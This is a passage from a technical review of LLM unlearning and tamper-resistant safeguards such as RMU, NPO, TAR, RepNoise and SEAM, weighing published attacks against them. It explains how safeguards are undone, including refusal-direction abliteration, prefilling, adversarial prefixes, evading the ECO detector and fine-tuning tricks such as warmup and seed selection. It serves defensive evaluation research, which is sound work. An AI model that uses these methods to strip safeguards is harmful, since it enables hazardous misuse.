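Every attack in the table recovered less knowledge from the NPO model than from the other two, except the one that reads intermediate layers. Łucki and colleagues see this as a sign of deeper unlearning, and think gradient ascent, from which NPO derives, may be a promising way to remove knowledge from the weights.

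The layer-by-layer results fit this view. Removing the direction at a single layer of the NPO model never brought accuracy above about 38%, compared with 56.7% for RMU. NPO's change seems to be spread through the network, so it can't be undone in one place. But Shankar and colleagues describe standard NPO as leaving a model at a sharp minimum of its loss, where small changes to the weights can reverse the unlearning. The full recovery after 1,000 harmless examples suggests that even a change spread across many layers can be easy to reverse.

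NPO also did more general damage than RMU. It lowered MMLU accuracy by six points, compared with one for RMU, and direction removal lowered it further, to 45.6%. Some of the hazardous knowledge that the attacks failed to recover may therefore have been lost as part of this damage. But damage alone does not make a model robust, since DPO lowered MMLU accuracy by 8.4 points and the attacks still recovered more hazardous knowledge from the DPO model than from the NPO model.

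Another possible explanation is that the attacks suited NPO less well. Łucki and colleagues altered the prefix loss to suit RMU and designed the character insertions specifically for RMU. A small change to the direction attack, estimating NPO's direction from Wikipedia text instead of the original model, raised recovery from 45.7% to 49.4%. All the figures in the table are lower bounds, and NPO's are probably further from the true worst case than RMU's.

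The results on cybersecurity questions, where the untouched model scored 42.6%, are more mixed. The prefix attack reached 37.0% on NPO and only 35.3% on RMU. Removing a direction at every layer of the NPO model gave 23.4%, but the attack had severely damaged the model rather than met resistance, since MMLU accuracy also fell to 25.6%, about the level of guessing. When Łucki and colleagues removed a direction at layer 15 only, the model scored 35.0% on the cybersecurity questions and 55.4% on MMLU.

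### When a separate detector does the forgetting

RMU's switch formed inside the model during training. Other methods build the detector openly. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts*, leave the language model's weights alone and train a much smaller model to estimate the probability $p_C(f\mid x)$ that a prompt $x$ concerns the forbidden subject. The method, known as ECO, then works as follows:

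$$\text{output}=\begin{cases}h(\mathrm{Corrupt}(\mathbf{e};\sigma)) & \text{if } p_C(f\mid x)\ge\tau,\\ h(\mathbf{e}) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here $h$ is the unchanged language model, $\mathbf{e}$ is the prompt's embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent its tokens), and $\tau$ is a threshold. When the detector flags a prompt, ECO changes one number in each token's embedding by an amount that depends on $\sigma$, and the model answers as if it knew nothing. Liu and colleagues tuned $\sigma$ on Zephyr-7B with 100 synthetic questions and reused that value on other models.

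ECO does better than RMU on the ordinary test. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, ECO lowered Zephyr-7B's biology accuracy from 64.2% to 24.7% and left its MMLU accuracy unchanged at 58.9%. RMU lowered biology accuracy to 29.7% and MMLU accuracy to 57.5%.

The first two steps of the procedure are easy here, because the method changes only the input and depends on the detector. The attacker's task is to find a version of the question that still makes sense to the language model but falls below the threshold:

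$$\min_{x'}\ p_C(f\mid x')\quad\text{subject to } x' \text{ asking the same thing as } x.$$

Suppose a share $m$ of such rewritten questions gets past the detector, and the rewriting does not confuse the language model. If the missed questions are no harder or easier than the rest, accuracy becomes

$$64.2\,m+24.7\,(1-m),$$

or about 44% when half get through and 60% when nine in ten do. RMU at least distorts what the model does with a question, whereas ECO does nothing at all to a question its detector misses.

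Łucki and colleagues only sketched an attack on ECO in an appendix, and say they ran no experiments. They found two kinds of detector in the code, one that examines tokens singly and one that judges whole prompts. They expected that splitting words in unusual ways would fool the first, though this may not work, since splitting words indiscriminately had barely changed RMU's score in their own tests. For the second, they pointed to existing research on attacking text classifiers. Liu and colleagues report that ECO's detectors catch some jailbreak prompts, and catch more when altered examples are added to the training data. However, their threat model assumes that attackers' prompts resemble those the detector was built for, and an adaptive attacker has no reason to write such prompts.

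Łucki and colleagues left ECO out of their main comparison because they do not regard it as unlearning. Anyone with the weights can run the language model without the detector. Liu and colleagues claim only that the system's outputs match those of a model that never saw the data, not that the knowledge has been removed. They also assume that users cannot access the weights, so attacking the detector is the right way to test their claim.

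### Attacks on newer methods

Several later papers reuse Łucki and colleagues' attacks. *Beyond Forgetting* uses direction removal and fine-tuning on 5 to 1,000 examples against methods that, like RMU, misdirect a model's internal representations. The attacks suit those methods because of this shared mechanism, but they would only be a starting point against a method that works differently.

*Mitigating Private Data Leakage in LLMs with Whiteout* (2026) includes two attacks designed for its own method, Whiteout. The method protects people's personal details by training the model on camouflage data that overwrites them. In one attack, the attacker knows the details of four out of five protected people and tries to recover the fifth person's details by retraining the model until it gives the other four correctly. The fifth person's details never came back. In the other, an attacker who knows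 everything about Whiteout tries to cancel the overwriting by running gradient ascent on the exact camouflage data at the same learning rate. This attack also had a 0% success rate on every model tested.

The retraining attack follows the logic of Deeb and Roger's protocol, which relies on unlearning treating all the facts alike. The paper's explanation for the attack's failure is that relearning is not the inverse of overwriting. This is plausible, particularly if each person's details were camouflaged differently, which would leave no shared change to reverse. But the attack may also have failed because it retrained on only four people's details, whereas Deeb and Roger trained on 628 facts.

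The erasure attack is weaker evidence because it left the model answering questions about the protected details with gibberish. The attack probably made the model collapse, as gradient ascent tends to do, and we can't tell from a collapsed model whether the original details were still there. The attacker had full knowledge of the defence but applied it too literally. A fairer test would score the model at many points before it collapsed, or use a loss with a lower bound, as NPO does.

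*WARP* (2025) fits an attack to a different goal, reconstructing the deleted data. It assumes that the attacker has the model's weights from before and after unlearning. The difference between them should reveal what the developer removed, but many methods train on the retain set at the same time, which also changes the weights. The attack therefore filters the difference, since noise from retain-set training could otherwise be mistaken for protection. It discards directions in which the retained data still pulls the unlearned model, keeps directions that were active in the original model, and then searches for the data point that would account for what is left.

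### How much do these attacks prove?

Łucki and colleagues optimised the prefix on six questions from the same benchmark they used for scoring, though ideally the six would have come from elsewhere. The biology test has 1,273 questions, so a prefix that merely gave away those six answers would raise accuracy by at most half a percentage point, whereas accuracy rose by 24 points. Choosing the best of many prefixes also inflates the score a little. If the 24 prefixes the team analysed were equally good and the reported one was the luckiest, chance would account for roughly 3 points of the rise.

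Prefixes that generalise to new questions may not generalise to new conditions, however. Some worked only with the chat template, the standard markup around a user's message, and others only without it. One scored 51.4% with the template and 31.2% without. A tester who tries only one format could miss an attack that works or overrate one that is fragile.

A more serious objection is that a model could recover a high multiple-choice score and still be of little use to someone who wanted an explanation, since the test scores only the choice of letter. With a suitable prefix, the RMU model discussed the questions fluently, but its answers were often wrong and overconfident. The prefixes with the highest multiple-choice scores did not always produce readable text.

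A model that has lost the knowledge cannot score 53.9% on four-option questions, however it writes, so the result refutes the claim that unlearning removed the knowledge. It does not show that an attacker could get dangerous help from the model. Testing that would require scoring free-text answers for correctness. The mismatch also affects tests that count a jailbreak as successful when the reply sounds cooperative, because they would have counted the fluent wrong answers as successes.

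Łucki and colleagues designed their attacks after studying the finished unlearning methods. This fits Athalye and colleagues' definition of an adaptive attack as one constructed after the defence is completely specified. Real attackers also have the advantage of hindsight. It would be unfair only if the attack stepped outside the threat model or supplied the model with the answers. If a developer changes the method to stop a published attack, Athalye and colleagues require a new attack that takes account of the change.

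Breaking one unlearning method is weak evidence against methods built differently. Łucki and colleagues conclude that existing unlearning is no different from safety training, but they tested only two unlearning methods, mostly on one model with seven billion weights, and one of the two resisted the attacks noticeably better than the safety-trained baseline. The attacks do show, more narrowly, that RMU left most of the hazardous knowledge in Zephyr-7B's weights. They are not evidence that RMU fails against the black-box attackers its developers had in mind. Those developers, Li and colleagues, had already found that fine-tuning easily disabled the protection.

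## Have methods built to resist fine-tuning survived independent tests?

RMU and NPO were not designed to withstand further training, so their failure under fine-tuning is weak evidence about methods built for that purpose. Two such methods appeared in 2024. Independent researchers have since tested both, and both failed within the threat models their developers had set.

### How the two defences work

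Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, introduced tampering attack resistance (TAR), which attacks the model over and over while training it. For biology knowledge, the procedure is as follows:

1. Unlearn the hazardous text in an ordinary way. TAR pushes the model's activations on that text towards random vectors, much as RMU does.
2. Copy the model and fine-tune the copy for 64 steps, as an attacker would.
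3. Measure how well the attacked copy handles hazardous text, and work out which change to the weights would make it do worse.
4. Apply that change to the model itself, together with a change that preserves performance on harmless text.
5. Repeat for 750 rounds with varied attacks.

In symbols, training solves

$$\min_\theta\ \lambda_{TR}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\left[\mathcal{L}_{TR}(\text{attack}(\theta))\right]+\lambda_{retain}\,\mathcal{L}_{retain}(\theta),$$

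where $\mathcal{L}_{TR}$ is low when the attacked model does badly on hazardous text, and the two $\lambda$s set the balance. An exact gradient would have to run back through all 64 steps of the simulated attack. TAR avoids this by treating the attack as a fixed shift in the weights, so that a gradient computed on the attacked copy can go straight to the original. Athalye and colleagues used the same kind of shortcut to get past image defences that had no usable derivative.

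The choice of $\mathcal{L}_{TR}$ mattered a great deal. When Tamirisa and colleagues maximised the attacker's own loss, the model learned to make that loss rise sharply for the first few steps, after which the attacker recovered. They switched to maximising entropy, which means training the attacked copy to spread its probability evenly over the possible next tokens. This eventually stopped the simulated attacks at every step.

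Tamirisa and colleagues claim that TAR resists "thousands of steps" of fine-tuning. They tested it on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with 28 fine-tuning attacks, the longest of them 5,000 steps. After the attacks, average accuracy on WMDP's biology questions was 31.3% for TAR, compared with 57.7% for RMU and 70.5% for the undefended model. They had added some of the attacks to the set because these had broken earlier versions of TAR. That is good practice during development, but it means that they had already adjusted the final version to withstand much of the test set.

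Representation noising (RepNoise), by Rosati and colleagues (2024), trains the model without a simulated attacker so that its activations on harmful questions and answers look like random noise at every layer. This should leave fine-tuning with nothing useful to build on. RepNoise targets the model's willingness to answer harmful questions of all kinds, but Rosati and colleagues described it as removing information about harmful representations. They reported that after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples, the model still refused more than 90% of harmful test questions. They also warned that a high enough learning rate breaks the defence.

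### What changed when outsiders ran the attacks

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024; ICLR 2025), Qi, Wei and colleagues at Princeton and Google tested the models that the TAR and RepNoise developers had released. The team included Nicholas Carlini, who had helped break many of the image defences described earlier. They used only fine-tuning, which both defences are meant to resist, and changed small details of the test setup one at a time.

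The RepNoise code fed the training examples to the attacker in the same order every time, so the attack always gave the same result. In their first test, Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples and ran the attack five times. At two of the three learning rates in the original tests, the worst of the five runs left the model almost as harmful as one with no defence.

TAR gave the same kind of result. Its developers had reported that two particular attacks failed completely and that a third recovered about 45% accuracy on the biology questions. Qi and colleagues ran each of the three five times with different random seeds. The reported figures fell within the range they saw, but the best run of every attack exceeded 60%. A hypothetical calculation shows how easily a single run can mislead. If an attack works one time in three, a tester who runs it once will probably record a failure, but the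 chance of at least one success in five runs is

$$1-\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^5\approx 87\%.$$

The results also depended on the software used for fine-tuning. Both original papers used custom training code. When Qi and colleagues repeated the attacks with a standard trainer from the machine-learning company Hugging Face, the attacks became more consistent, and RepNoise ended up about as vulnerable as the undefended model. The two RepNoise set-ups also differed slightly in which tokens counted towards the loss, so the trainer may not explain the whole change.

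The most informative change came from studying the attacker's loss on TAR. Qi and colleagues saw the loss spike sharply in the first few steps because of extremely large gradients, and they suspected that these steps were wrecking the model before the attack could make progress. A common remedy is warmup, in which the learning rate starts near zero and rises gradually. One of the original attacks already had a 30-step warmup, so its tenth step ran at a third of the full rate. Qi and colleagues lengthened the warmup to 100 steps, so the tenth step ran at a tenth of the full rate, and then let the rate decline. The spike mostly disappeared, and the attack, which had sometimes failed, now recovered most of the lost accuracy every time.

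This looks a lot like the problem that Tamirisa and colleagues thought they had solved by switching to entropy. Their new loss worked throughout the attacks simulated in training, but when the attacker used other settings, much of the protection again came from the attack's first steps. This is also the closest parallel in unlearning research to the masked gradients of the image defences, because the attack failed through bad steps while the knowledge was still in the model.

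The first model that TAR's developers released could answer WMDP questions at a rate above guessing without any attack. The usual WMDP test gives the model a bare question and compares the probabilities of the letters A to D. The model scored about 25% on this test, the level of guessing. Qi and colleagues put the same questions in the model's usual chat format, let it answer freely, and had GPT-4o or a person identify the option it chose. Accuracy rose above 45%.

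TAR's developers had meanwhile found that biology text had contaminated their retain set, and they released a corrected second version. It showed no such jump. It did, however, often answer harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" with nonsense. On 100 such questions, the replies had an average perplexity of 16.4, compared with 3.8 for the undefended model. (Perplexity measures how unexpected another language model finds a text, so a high value suggests garbled writing.)

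The damage went well beyond biology:

| | No defence | TAR, first release | TAR, second release |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple choice) | 65.7 | 55.7 | 55.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 74.4 | 1.5 | 4.8 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 54.7 | 4.0 | 21.1 |
| BBH (varied reasoning) | 56.1 | 3.4 | 24.9 |
| Harmful requests answered (HEx-PHI) | 4.3 | 29.9 | 18.8 |

Tamirisa and colleagues had measured general ability mainly with MMLU, where TAR lowers the score by about ten points. A tester whose utility constraint relied on MMLU alone might accept that loss as moderate, and would not notice that the model could barely do arithmetic any more. The collapse also fits TAR's last place in Dahlgren and Muhamed's comparison. The final row covers a different safeguard and shows that training with TAR made the model more willing to help with harmful requests in general.

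Qi and colleagues also objected to the headline average. Of the 28 attacks, 20 were fine-tuning on the same dataset with different settings, and only two used low-rank adaptation, which both teams found largely broke TAR. Suppose that 26 attacks score 28% and the other two score 65%. The average is

$$\frac{26\times28+2\times65}{28}\approx 30.6\%,$$

close to the figure in the original paper, even though an attacker could choose one of the two methods that work. A revised version of the TAR paper runs each attack with three seeds and reports an average of 35.2% over 26 attacks. It acknowledges that robustness to low-rank adaptation and to some unfamiliar learning rates varies. Repeating the runs makes the average more reliable, but averaging over seeds still hides the best run.

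### A broken defence or a fragile measurement?

Some of these findings show that a defence is broken, meaning that some permitted attack dependably recovers the unlearned knowledge. Others show only that a measurement is fragile, meaning that the result depends on arbitrary choices such as the order of the examples.

The seed experiments are evidence of both. They reproduced the original numbers, so TAR's developers had not misreported them, but the developers had drawn one result from a very wide distribution and treated it as typical. An attacker who runs the attack five times can keep the best result, which is enough to break the defence. The warmup result is stronger evidence because the attack succeeded every time. It also used 1,000 steps, a fifth of the longest attack that the developers said TAR could resist.

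The chat-format result mainly concerns measurement. The first release's score of 25% was wrong even before anyone attacked it, and the corrected release did not have this problem. The table of side effects concerns the utility constraint, and would count against TAR even if no attack had succeeded.

Qi and colleagues also tested whether the knowledge was gone, using the same reasoning as Łucki and colleagues. They fine-tuned the TAR model only on its retain set, the text it was supposed to keep handling well. This should not teach the model anything it had unlearned, yet it restored much of the accuracy on hazardous biology. Fine-tuning the RepNoise model on 100 harmless examples largely brought back its harmful answers. Both defences had therefore only suppressed what their developers described as unlearned or removed.

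TAR still made it harder for two of the original attacks to recover the knowledge. Qi and colleagues accept that such defences may make attacks take more effort in some cases, and Deeb and Roger's wider search for settings against RepNoise also suggests this.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper et al., 2025) describes this gap as general. Developers claim their methods resist thousands of fine-tuning steps, but the methods resist only several hundred in second-party tests.

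Developers and outsiders probably get different results partly because developers improve a defence until the attacks fail, while outsiders improve an attack until it works. Publication bias may widen the gap, as it probably does for image defences, but one careful, successful attack is enough to raise the worst-case recovered score, however many others fail.

Step counts are also a poor measure of the gap. TAR's resistance depended more on the learning-rate schedule and the random seed than on how long the attack ran, so a claim about 5,000 steps applies to only one family of settings.

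### Attacks that skip fine-tuning

Even a defence that stopped every form of fine-tuning would leave other ways to use a downloaded model. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tried two that involve no training at all:

- Abliteration is a version of the direction removal described earlier. Here the direction is the one that carries refusal, and the attacker edits the weights so that the model can no longer use it.
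- Prefilling means writing the first few words of a cooperative reply and letting the model continue.

The tests covered TAR and a newer defence called SEAM, which is designed to make harmful fine-tuning backfire. SEAM trains the model so that the gradient for harmful answers points the opposite way from the gradient for useful ones. An attacker who follows the harmful gradient then damages the model's general ability.

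The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave a harmful answer before and after abliteration on three sets of harmful requests.

| | No added defence | SEAM | TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 13% → 85% | 2% → 73% | 5% → 26% |
| AdvBench | 5% → 97% | 0% → 96% | 4% → 62% |
| HarmBench | 7% → 97% | 1% → 93% | 29% → 33% |

Prefilling with one fixed phrase had much less effect on this model, adding at most nine percentage points. Abliteration did little damage to the models' general ability, lowering the SEAM model's MMLU accuracy from 63.0% to 61.5% and raising the TAR model's by one percentage point.

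The success rates after abliteration favor the attacker because Kuo and colleagues counted a request as answered if any of 96 altered models answered it. They made these models by editing one layer at a time at three strengths. The figures before abliteration come from one model. Someone who used separate requests to pick one altered model in advance would have succeeded against SEAM 58% of the time on BeaverTails, 84% on AdvBench and only 8% on HarmBench. With ten models chosen this way, the success rate was at least 70% on all three. An attacker can easily store ten versions of a model, so SEAM's failure does not depend on counting answers from all 96.

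The evidence about TAR is weaker. Kuo and colleagues trained their own version to refuse harmful requests, using simulated attacks of 4 to 16 steps instead of the original 64. Tamirisa and colleagues had claimed little benefit from using TAR this way. In their tests, attacks on the refusal version succeeded 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model. Kuo and colleagues also report inconsistent figures for TAR. The result for the full abliteration search on HarmBench is 33% in one table and 77% in another.

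*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper, reaches the same general conclusion on other models. It combined malicious system prompts with prefilling, and separately removed refusal from the model's internal representations. These attacks substantially raised the rate of harmful answers from Qwen3.5-9B, a small model with safety built into its pretraining, and a one-billion-weight Llama with a self-destructive defence.

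The general point follows from taking the maximum over attacks. If $R_{tune}$, $R_{edit}$ and $R_{prompt}$ are the best results from fine-tuning, from direct edits to the model and from prompts, then

$$R_B(M)=\max\left(R_{tune},\ R_{edit},\ R_{prompt}\right).$$

Lowering $R_{tune}$ does not improve the worst case if one of the other two is already higher. Kuo and colleagues' own remedy, for example, adds simulated abliteration to the training loop, as TAR does with fine-tuning. On the 8B model, this lowered abliteration's success rate by 34 points and left fine-tuning's unchanged. Combining it with TAR gave success rates of 43.0% for fine-tuning and 67.0% for abliteration, so an attacker would choose abliteration.

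All of these tests measured refusal, and refusal training isn't meant to remove a model's knowledge. Abliteration could not recover knowledge that an unlearning method had really removed. The results still matter for unlearning because many methods turn out to suppress knowledge instead of removing it. For example, direction removal completely restored RMU's accuracy without any fine-tuning.

### Unlearning designed to withstand relearning

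Three more recent approaches try to make the unlearning itself harder to reverse.

Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, use sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM). At each step, training looks for the small change $\delta$ to the weights that does most to undo the forgetting, and then improves the forgetting at that point:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\|\delta\|\le\rho}\ \mathcal{L}_{forget}(\theta+\delta).$$

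This method resembles TAR but simulates a much simpler attack, a single step of limited size $\rho$. If forgetting holds everywhere within that distance, fine-tuning has to move the weights further to reverse it. By O'Brien and colleagues' count, the largest attack on biology knowledge in Fan and colleagues' paper took 15 steps and processed 60 examples.

Other researchers have tested SAM with larger attacks. In Yan and colleagues' test on the Harry Potter novels, 100 steps restored the model's answers to 77% of their original score. Xiao and colleagues, who propose a rival method, ran Deeb and Roger's attack for up to 100 passes through the four-fifths of the forget set that the attacker has. For cybersecurity, that is about 490 short sentences and, over 100 passes, 49,000 examples processed, some 800 times Fan and colleagues' maximum. SAM added no lasting protection on this task, as NPO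 ended at 57.7% with SAM and 57.1% without it, compared with the model's score of 57.6% before any unlearning.

Xiao and colleagues' own method, minor component unlearning (MCU), builds on their finding that relearning quickly reverses changes along the directions in which a model's activations vary most. Before unlearning begins, MCU records the activations on the forget set and finds their mean and their few directions of greatest variance. It subtracts these from each activation before computing the forget loss:

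$$\mathcal{P}_\perp(\mathbf{h})=\mathbf{h}-\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}(\mathbf{h}\cdot\mathbf{v}_k)\,\mathbf{v}_k.$$

Here $\mathbf{v}_0$ is the direction of the mean, and the other $\mathbf{v}_k$ are the directions of greatest variance. The loss uses only the part of the activation that remains after removing these directions, so forgetting has to happen mostly in directions that relearning restores slowly.

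MCU modifies other unlearning methods. It worked best when combined with MLP Breaking, which trains parts of the network to give outputs unrelated to their original ones, and a filter called CIR (collapse of irrelevant representations), which removes the most widely shared directions from each weight update. The table gives accuracy after the relearning attack. Random guessing would score 25% on the two WMDP subjects.

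| | Cybersecurity | Biology | Dates of events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6% | 64.0% | 68.4% |
| MLP Breaking | 55.8% | 58.8% | 51.5% |
| With MCU | 52.0% | 57.5% | 49.5% |
| With CIR | 37.2% | 29.7% | 39.4% |
| With CIR and SAM | 28.5% | 31.4% | 36.9% |
| With CIR and MCU | 31.6% | 26.4% | 30.9% |

Most of the gain comes from CIR, an earlier method by Sondej and Yang. MCU alone barely helps, though it adds something when combined with CIR. SAM also does better with CIR than it did with NPO, which suggests that NPO was partly responsible for SAM's earlier failure. On cybersecurity, SAM with CIR beats MCU with CIR, but only by three points on about 41 held-out questions, so the result does not settle which is better.

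These are good results against a long attack, and the combination of MLP Breaking, CIR and MCU lost only 0.4 to 1.3 points on MMLU. It also reduced recovery on two other models, Gemma2-9B and Qwen3-8B. But Xiao and colleagues ran all the tests themselves, and they chose $K$, the number of directions to remove, partly by looking for low accuracy after the attack. The defence was therefore tuned to a known attack, which a real attacker would adapt to the finished model. The choice of $K$ can make a large difference. On biology, the score after relearning was 36.7% with $K=2$, worse than with CIR alone, and 24.3% with $K=4$.

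Xiao and colleagues also designed an attack specifically for MCU. The attacker has the original model and trains the unlearned one to reproduce its activations on the known part of the forget set. They describe this as strictly stronger than ordinary relearning, but on cybersecurity it reached only 28.7%, compared with 31.6% for ordinary relearning. An attacker with this extra access could still use ordinary relearning, so the lower score suggests that the adapted attack was poorly suited to MCU, and it adds little to the evidence for MCU.

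Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, observe that fine-tuning leaves most of a model's old weights nearly unchanged. They therefore apply an ordinary unlearning method first, then train a new model from random weights to match the unlearned model's outputs. The new model never had the weights that stored the knowledge, so it can learn only what the outputs reveal. A variant that needs less compute adds random noise to the unlearned model's own weights, then trains the noised model to match the outputs from before the noise was added. More noise should destroy more of the hidden knowledge, but the model then needs more training to recover.

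Qi and colleagues exposed a weakness that this method addresses more directly than TAR does, by trying to remove the stored knowledge rather than only making it harder to recover. It takes far more compute than a short fine-tuning run, though less than filtering the data and pretraining again. Lee and colleagues tested it against relearning, but neither Xiao and colleagues nor Kuo and colleagues included it in their comparisons.

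Xiao and colleagues list jailbreaks and quantisation as tests still to be done on MCU. Direction removal would be another obvious test, because it takes little computing and has already undone RMU, which also works by changing activations.

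## Can a standard set of attacks replace attacks fitted to the method?

Studying a defence and designing an attack for it takes time and skill, and few outsiders will do it for every new method. It would be easier for every developer to run the same fixed set of attacks, called a suite, and report the strongest result. Researchers who study image classifiers have had such a suite since 2020.

### What AutoAttack found

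Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, built AutoAttack from four attacks that need no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that choose their own step size. They start with large steps and check progress at preset iterations. If fewer than three-quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, they halve the step size and return to the best image so far. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that alters the label. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes and keeps those that help, without using gradients. An image counts against the defence if any of the four attacks succeeds on it.

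One of the PGD versions uses a new loss, because the usual one (cross-entropy) can fail when a model is very confident. If the correct label has a probability of almost 1, the gradient is so small that the computer rounds it to zero. A developer can cause this without making the model any more robust, just by multiplying its raw output scores by a large constant. The new loss is a ratio of differences between scores:

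$$-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\ne y}z_i}{z_{\pi_1}-z_{\pi_3}}.$$

Here $z_y$ is the score for the correct label, and $z_{\pi_1}$ and $z_{\pi_3}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying every score by 1,000 leaves the ratio unchanged. On one defended model, accuracy under PGD was 79.7% with the usual loss and 41.2% with a version of the new loss.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 models from recent conference papers, and tested models with random components separately. For all but one of the 49, accuracy under attack was lower than the original paper had reported, and for 13 it was lower by more than 10 percentage points. The exception differed by 0.03 points. Croce and Hein did not adapt the attack to individual defences, which means that many of the original tests were weaker than a good generic attack.

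Using a variety of attacks mattered a great deal. One defence had 89.5% accuracy against PGD with the usual loss but 0% with the new loss. Three of the four attacks each fell at least 59 points short of the best attack on at least one model. Croce and Hein recommended AutoAttack as a minimal test for any new defence but did not claim it was the strongest possible attack.

### Why its authors still asked for adaptive attacks

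*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) used AutoAttack to run a public leaderboard that grew to more than 120 entries. *VanillaBench* (2026) describes it as the most widely used standardised benchmark for adversarial robustness. An earlier site, RobustML, relied entirely on outsiders to submit attacks, and they submitted too few to keep it up to date.

RobustBench excludes models whose gradients are generally zero, models that behave randomly and models that run an optimisation while classifying an image. Croce and colleagues explain that such defences often make standard attacks fail without adding much real robustness, and that no standard test works well across them. They chose to limit entries so that the leaderboard would be reliable.

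They also invited outsiders to submit adaptive attacks, partly to stop developers from fitting new defences to AutoAttack. Each entry shows the model's accuracy under AutoAttack and the lowest accuracy that any attack has reached. For the three top-ranked models in the paper, other attacks lowered accuracy by at most 0.06 points below the AutoAttack result. The gap was this small because all three models used versions of adversarial training, which leaves gradients usable.

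The suite did much worse on a k-winners-take-all network, which is designed to mask its gradients. The network's developers had reported 52.4% accuracy under attack, and AutoAttack reduced this to 18.5%. Croce and colleagues noticed that Square Attack, which does not use gradients, did much better than the attacks that do. They restarted it 30 times instead of once, and accuracy fell to 7.4%. Tramèr and colleagues had brought accuracy almost to zero with an averaging attack they designed for this defence.

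AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond the gradient attacks. The warning means the score may be unreliable, but someone still has to design a better attack.

Unlearning is a harder case for a standard suite because its methods work in very different ways, such as scrambling activations, lowering the probability of answers or putting a detector in front of the model. Several of these methods resemble the defences that RobustBench excludes, so a suite that accepts every unlearning method may not show the close agreement seen at the top of the RobustBench table.

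### A suite for unlearned models

The largest attempt so far is by Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They used eight methods to unlearn hazardous biology from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, saved eight checkpoints from each, and added one publicly released TAR model, for a total of 65 models.

They ran five input-space attacks, which change only the prompt. GCG and AutoPrompt use gradients to search for text, BEAST searches for text that the model finds likely, and an adapted version of PAIR has another language model write the text. The fifth attack is a prompt written by hand. The six tampering attacks change the model itself:

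- adding an optimised perturbation to the embeddings of the prompt
- adding one to the activations at an inner layer
- deleting 15% of the weights
- fine-tuning on Wikipedia text
- fine-tuning on biology papers with low-rank adaptation
- fine-tuning all the weights on biology papers

Each attack had to use the same string or change for every question, so it could not force the right answer to each question separately.

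Che and colleagues then chose the best checkpoint from each method using an unlearning score:

$$S=\frac{\text{fall in WMDP biology accuracy}-\text{fall in utility}}{\text{original accuracy}-\text{accuracy from guessing}}.$$

Utility is a weighted average of scores on two multiple-choice tests, MMLU and AGIEval, and on MT-Bench, which grades written answers and counts for half. A model scores 1 if its accuracy on the hazardous questions drops to chance and it loses no utility.

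| | WMDP biology, no attack | Best input-space attack | Best tampering attack | MMLU | MT-Bench (out of 10) | Unlearning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70% | 75% | 71% | 64% | 7.8 | 0.00 |
| GradDiff | 25% | 27% | 67% | 52% | 1.3 | 0.17 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 59% | 6.8 | 0.84 |
| RMU + LAT | 32% | 39% | 64% | 60% | 7.1 | 0.73 |
| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% | 59% | 7.1 | 0.78 |
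| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 59% | 7.6 | 0.95 |
| RR | 26% | 28% | 66% | 61% | 7.6 | 0.96 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 54% | 1.2 | 0.09 |
| PB&J | 31% | 32% | 64% | 63% | 7.8 | 0.85 |

(GradDiff combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. LAT adds adversarial training on the activations. ELM trains the model to imitate one with no knowledge of the subject, RR pushes activations on the subject away from their original directions, and PB&J removes chosen directions from a few layers.)

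For every method except TAR, the best tampering attack recovered at least 70% of the accuracy that unlearning had removed. RR has the highest unlearning score, yet tampering brought its accuracy back up to 66%. A developer who tested RR only with the five input-space attacks would have reported an accuracy of 28%.

Che and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning can undo state-of-the-art unlearning within 16 steps, although four of the runs they list took 25 or 50 steps on 400 examples. But one attack took a single step on 64 texts from the retain set, which consists of biology papers without the hazardous material, and raised accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. As with Łucki and colleagues' ten retain-set examples, that is too little training for the gain to be new learning.

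### What the suite missed

Che and colleagues rightly gave TAR little credit for its apparently robust result of 36%, because the model could barely write fluent answers. The figure is also probably far below the true worst case. Qi and colleagues had recovered more than 60% from the released TAR models with attacks of up to 1,000 steps, and the most dependable of these used a warmup of 100 steps. The longest fine-tuning run in the suite lasted 50 steps, only half the length of that warmup.

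The results for RMU are similar. The best of the five input-space attacks recovered 18% of the accuracy lost to RMU, while the prefix that Łucki and colleagues fitted to RMU on Zephyr-7B recovered 70%. Direction removal, which is not in the suite, recovered all of the lost accuracy. The two teams unlearned different base models, so the comparison is imperfect, but the gap between the input-space attacks is large.

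### How many different attacks does a suite need?

Che and colleagues made a table of how much each of the 11 attacks raised the WMDP accuracy of each of the 65 models. They then used principal component analysis, which finds a few underlying patterns that can reproduce most of the variation in a table. Three patterns accounted for 89% of the variation, so three numbers about a model are enough to roughly predict how it will do against all 11 attacks.

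The overlap between attacks suggests that a small suite requiring little compute may be enough. Much of that overlap is among the five input-space attacks, whose success rates correlated with one another at 0.78 to 0.97, so running all five reveals little more than running one or two. The tampering attacks were less alike, and fine-tuning all the weights gave noticeably different results from one setting to another.

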